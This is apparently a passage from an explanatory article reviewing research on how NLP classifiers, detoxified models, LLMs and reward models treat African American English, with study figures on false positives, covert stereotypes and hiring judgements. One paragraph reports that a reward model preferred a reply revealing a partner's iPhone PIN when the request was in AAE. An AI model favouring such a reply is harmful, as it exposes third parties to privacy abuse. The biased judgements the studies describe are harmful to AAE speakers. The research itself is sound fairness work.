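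A stricter test, called equality of opportunity, requires that people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it in both groups, which here means equal false-positive rates. Counterfactual fairness compares individual messages instead of groups, and requires a message to get the same result whichever dialect it is written in.

Equal false-positive rates don't guarantee fairness either. Suppose only 50 of Group B's posts are abusive, and the filter deletes 90% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless ones in both groups. It deletes 180 abusive and 80 harmless posts from Group A, and 45 abusive and 95 harmless posts from Group B. Harmless posts make up 31% of the deletions in Group A but 68% in Group B. A site that suspended people for having posts deleted would be wrong about Group B much more often.

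### How classifiers learned to penalize AAE

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that a real classifier had nearly equal accuracy but very unequal mistakes. They studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first has about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used the statistical model behind TwitterAAE to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second.

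The correlations don't prove that the crowdworkers misjudged AAE. The first collection, for example, began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may be unusual.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Both classifiers were older networks without the pretraining of models like BERT. The last column of the table shows how often each classifier labeled a tweet offensive (first collection) or abusive (second) when the crowdworkers had not.

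| Collection | Tweets | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the second collection, accuracy differed by only 1.3 points, but the false-positive rate was almost six times as high for AAE. On the first, the classifier was more accurate on AAE but still called nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. Crowdworkers labelled 77% of that collection offensive, so a classifier that usually answered "offensive" for AAE would often agree with them. These figures also assume the crowdworkers' labels are correct. If they labelled some harmless AAE tweets offensive, the true false-positive rates would be higher.

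The classifiers reproduced the pattern on new tweets. On TwitterAAE, the first classifier gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. Because TwitterAAE can't be used to establish who wrote a tweet, Sap and colleagues also used tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. For these tweets, the average was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. One would expect this smaller gap if many African Americans tweet mostly in MAE. Sap and colleagues assumed without testing that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

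Their last experiment tested whether information about dialect changes people's judgments. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. They showed some workers only the tweet, told others its likely dialect as well, and instructed the rest to consider the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when workers saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told to consider race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the instructions about race made a significant difference, lowering "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

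So a tweet's label depends partly on what the annotator knows about its author. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because three-quarters of the crowdworkers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from AAE speakers would be a better standard.

The problem extends beyond two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that classifiers trained on any of five collections called AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reduced the problem by training a hate speech classifier while discouraging it from using signs of AAE. This substantially lowered the false-positive rate for AAE and barely affected hate speech detection.

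### The cost of making a model less toxic

Biased labels can also make a language model worse at AAE. Detoxification adjusts a model to produce fewer slurs, threats and insults. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, a model from 2019. One method continued its training on comments labelled non-toxic. Another steered its wording with a classifier, and a third did so with a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four methods depend on labelled comments.

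The methods reduced toxicity but made GPT-2 worse at predicting harmless text, especially in AAE. Xu and colleagues compared harmless AAE tweets with MAE versions of the same tweets. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the AAE versions. As they strengthened one steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity can rise enormously when a method assigns almost no probability to a few words, so human ratings are a better guide to the practical effect.

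For those ratings, Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. Detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style. The largest difference was in staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred one method's output only half as often for AAE prompts as for MAE prompts. But Xu and colleagues note that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE, which makes the ratings of fluency and style less reliable.

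C4's word filter had a similar effect, removing AAE pages at a much higher rate than white-aligned ones. In both cases, a measure against offensive language also reduced a model's exposure to a dialect or its ability to use it, so AAE speakers have to write in MAE to get good service.

### Judging the speaker

A model can understand a sentence perfectly well and still think less of the person who wrote it. Sociolinguists study this reaction in people with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models:

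1. They took a tweet in AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and its MAE version, "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be".
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
4. They compared the two probabilities across about 2,000 pairs.

The strength of a word's association with AAE is

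association = average of log( P(word | AAE version) / P(word | MAE version) )

The prompt never mentions race. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the MAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An association of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models and asked the models directly about African Americans. The table shows the strongest associations for three of the models.

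| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

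GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely complimentary when asked openly about African Americans, but entirely negative when given only text in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues reported that these hidden associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in Americans since 1933. The comparison is indirect because those studies asked people openly about African Americans, and people might also react more negatively to text in the dialect than their stated opinions suggest.

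The next tests asked models to make decisions. The jobs they linked least with AAE, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Across occupations, a job's association with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In the criminal cases, the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. Hofmann and colleagues found that models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in MAE. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with MAE. No court decides cases this way, and the test compares the probabilities of two words instead of asking for a reasoned verdict. The figures are evidence of prejudice, but they can't be used to predict how often a real system would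 convict.

Larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers, didn't clearly reduce the hidden prejudice either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the hidden associations was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference. The gap between open and hidden attitudes therefore grew because the open ones improved. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so human feedback may not explain the whole change.

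Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and noisy text. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English could explain the results. Every AAE feature they examined, including habitual "be" and a missing "is", triggered the stereotypes on its own.

### Tests on newer models

The prejudice was still there in 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

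| Question | Average change (points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 |

Some of the drop in the "professional" rating may reflect formality, because AAE is uncommon in business letters and the test had no informal MAE version for comparison. Formality can't justify a lower rating for intelligence. The test also used few texts, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of these features than a typical message by an AAE speaker.

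In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors check for most often but not dialect bias. An employer who tested a hiring program only by swapping names would therefore miss the larger dialect bias.

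Bias can also depend on whether a model rates texts separately or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, three models rated matched tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally favoured MAE when they rated each tweet separately, and the bias usually grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. A program that ranks job applicants also compares them side by side.

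Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse in those comparisons. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same for German. Naming a dialect is different from naming a race, so training against open racism may not cover insults to a way of speaking. That could explain why GPT-4 complimented African Americans when asked about them openly but still showed bias when the prompt named their dialect.

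The weakest recent evidence comes from *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), which tested ten open models on judgments about tenants, neighbours and roommates. AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average. But replacing the dialect text with a trivial detail, such as whether someone likes red or blue, changed the probabilities only modestly less. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely in descriptions of a roommate, which no coherent stereotype would explain.

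Their comparison of two Nigerian varieties is more informative because both point to the same nationality. Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely than MAE did, while Nigerian Standard English made them less likely. The models therefore appear to respond to a variety's prestige as well as to its speakers' origin. A language model produced the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

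### Does calling dialect "noise" make one variety the norm?

Robustness research often lists dialect alongside typos. Critics object that this treats Mainstream American English (MAE) as clean text and everything else as damage. Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues (2020) supply much of the reasoning for this objection in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers' motivations were often vague and their methods often didn't fit those motivations. They asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to consider how language relates to social hierarchy.

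By that standard, "accuracy fell on dialect input" is an incomplete finding, because it makes the input sound like the cause when the developer's choice of training text may be just as responsible. Calling AAE noise also suggests converting it to MAE before the model reads it, which leaves the model unchanged and treats the speaker as the one in error. Eisenstein similarly worried that normalizing a tweet can erase the identity its author meant to convey.

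Sap and colleagues' results show that the choice of norm has practical effects. When crowdworkers judge AAE by the conventions of another dialect, they can label an ordinary greeting as offensive, and a classifier trained on those labels then flags similar posts by other people.

One reply is that invariance tests remain useful whatever researchers call the variation, because they don't have to treat either version of a message as the original. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* uses a measure with this property:

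gap = average of | score of MAE version − score of AAE version |

Swapping the two dialects doesn't change this measure. It also includes differences that cancel out in an average. If a model rates the MAE version two points higher in one pair and the AAE version two points higher in another, the average difference is zero but the gap is two.

The reply successfully defends the tests, because without matched texts nobody could have shown that models rate the same person as less hireable when that person writes in African American English. But the reply doesn't justify calling dialect "noise", and the tests work without that label.

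Matched texts leave out the topics and situations that go with a dialect in real life, so they can understate the harm. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also used unmatched tweets, and got much the same results.

Closing a gap in scores also involves a norm, because someone has to decide which score both versions should get. The side-by-side study trained Llama-3.1-8B to give AAE tweets the scores it had given their MAE versions. The researchers said they chose the MAE scores because these were less negative, and that they did not intend MAE as a standard. The training narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others, including intelligence when the model rated tweets separately.

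### When should the answer stay the same?

The answer to a mathematics problem shouldn't depend on dialect, and neither should medical advice for the same symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found that non-clinical information affected the treatment language models recommended. Gourabathina told MIT News that people often train and test such models on medical exam questions, then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Patients' messages are often less carefully written than exam questions.

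Style can carry clinical information, though. "My chest hurts" and "my chest hurts a bit lol" report the same symptom, but the second might come from someone who is in less pain or who plays pain down. A fair test has to change the style without changing this information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models' choices with clinicians' when the patient's gender or the text's style or format changes, and notes that some forms of writing may hide or downplay clinical details. Clinicians' choices are a useful comparison but not a standard of fairness, since clinicians can be biased too.

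In hiring, it matters whether the program judges the text or the person. The editor of a magazine written in MAE can reasonably ask applicants for a writing sample in MAE. That doesn't justify a program inferring from a casual message in AAE that its writer is lazy.

The same words sometimes deserve different treatment depending on who says them. Sap and colleagues note that some communities have reclaimed slurs that remain offensive when outsiders use them. A filter that ignores the speaker will either delete harmless greetings or leave real abuse in place. But a filter rarely knows who is speaking, and guessing someone's race from dialect is a form of profiling. Counterfactual fairness requires ignoring the dialect, while the crowdworker experiment suggests that knowing it changes how people read a tweet, and no formula resolves that conflict. Looking at how the people in a conversation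 respond to each other may be a better guide than guessing their race.

### Should a chatbot reply in dialect?

A chatbot that understands a user's dialect need not reply in it. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages by native speakers of each of ten varieties of English, then counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages for American English, 72% for British English, 16% for Indian English, 3% for African American English and 2% for Jamaican English. Even the replies to British users often used American spelling.

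Native speakers then rated the replies. They rated replies to the other eight varieties 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 9% worse for comprehension and 15% worse for condescension than replies to the two standard varieties. The messages came from different sources, such as letters, text messages and Reddit, and different people rated each variety, so dialect may not explain all of the difference.

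Asking the models to match the user's style didn't solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 imitated the dialects, its replies showed less comprehension and more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18% worse for stereotyping. Dunlap and McCoy found that models' AAE expressed stereotypes in a very positive tone, so a check for hostile language would probably miss them.

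The preference for standard replies may come partly from reward models, programs that score possible replies during training as a substitute for human ratings. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to convert the text to AAE. All 17 picked the better reply less often in AAE, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. One case was a safety problem. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model preferred a refusal if the text was in MAE but preferred the reply that gave the PIN if it was in AAE.

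Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured MAE replies even when the user wrote in AAE. The evidence for a general bias against AAE is less consistent. Every reward model gave higher average scores to the MAE version of the converted replies. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written, 11 of the 17 scored the AAE version higher on average, though two of those differences weren't significant. Awkward conversions may therefore partly explain the strong preference for MAE in the first test. The second test was also limited because it scored the texts without a prompt.

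Few researchers have asked dialect speakers what they want from language technology. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German. Respondents especially favoured tools that accept dialect, such as virtual assistants, and above all tools that accept speech. They were less keen on tools that produce dialect, such as translation programs and spellcheckers. Opinions varied among subgroups, and AAE has a different history, so the results can't be assumed to hold for its speakers. The survey does suggest that developers should prioritise understanding dialect and make replies in dialect optional.

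The case for producing dialect is stronger when the text goes out under the user's own name. If a phone suggests MAE wording to someone writing in AAE, accepting the suggestion changes how that person sounds to friends. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shows that developers can reduce a model's preference for MAE without retraining it, by finding a direction in its internal representations that corresponds to dialect and adding it while the model runs. This shifted the preference more than changing the prompt or fine-tuning did. A keyboard could offer this adjustment as a setting, so that users could choose their dialect instead of having a program guess it.
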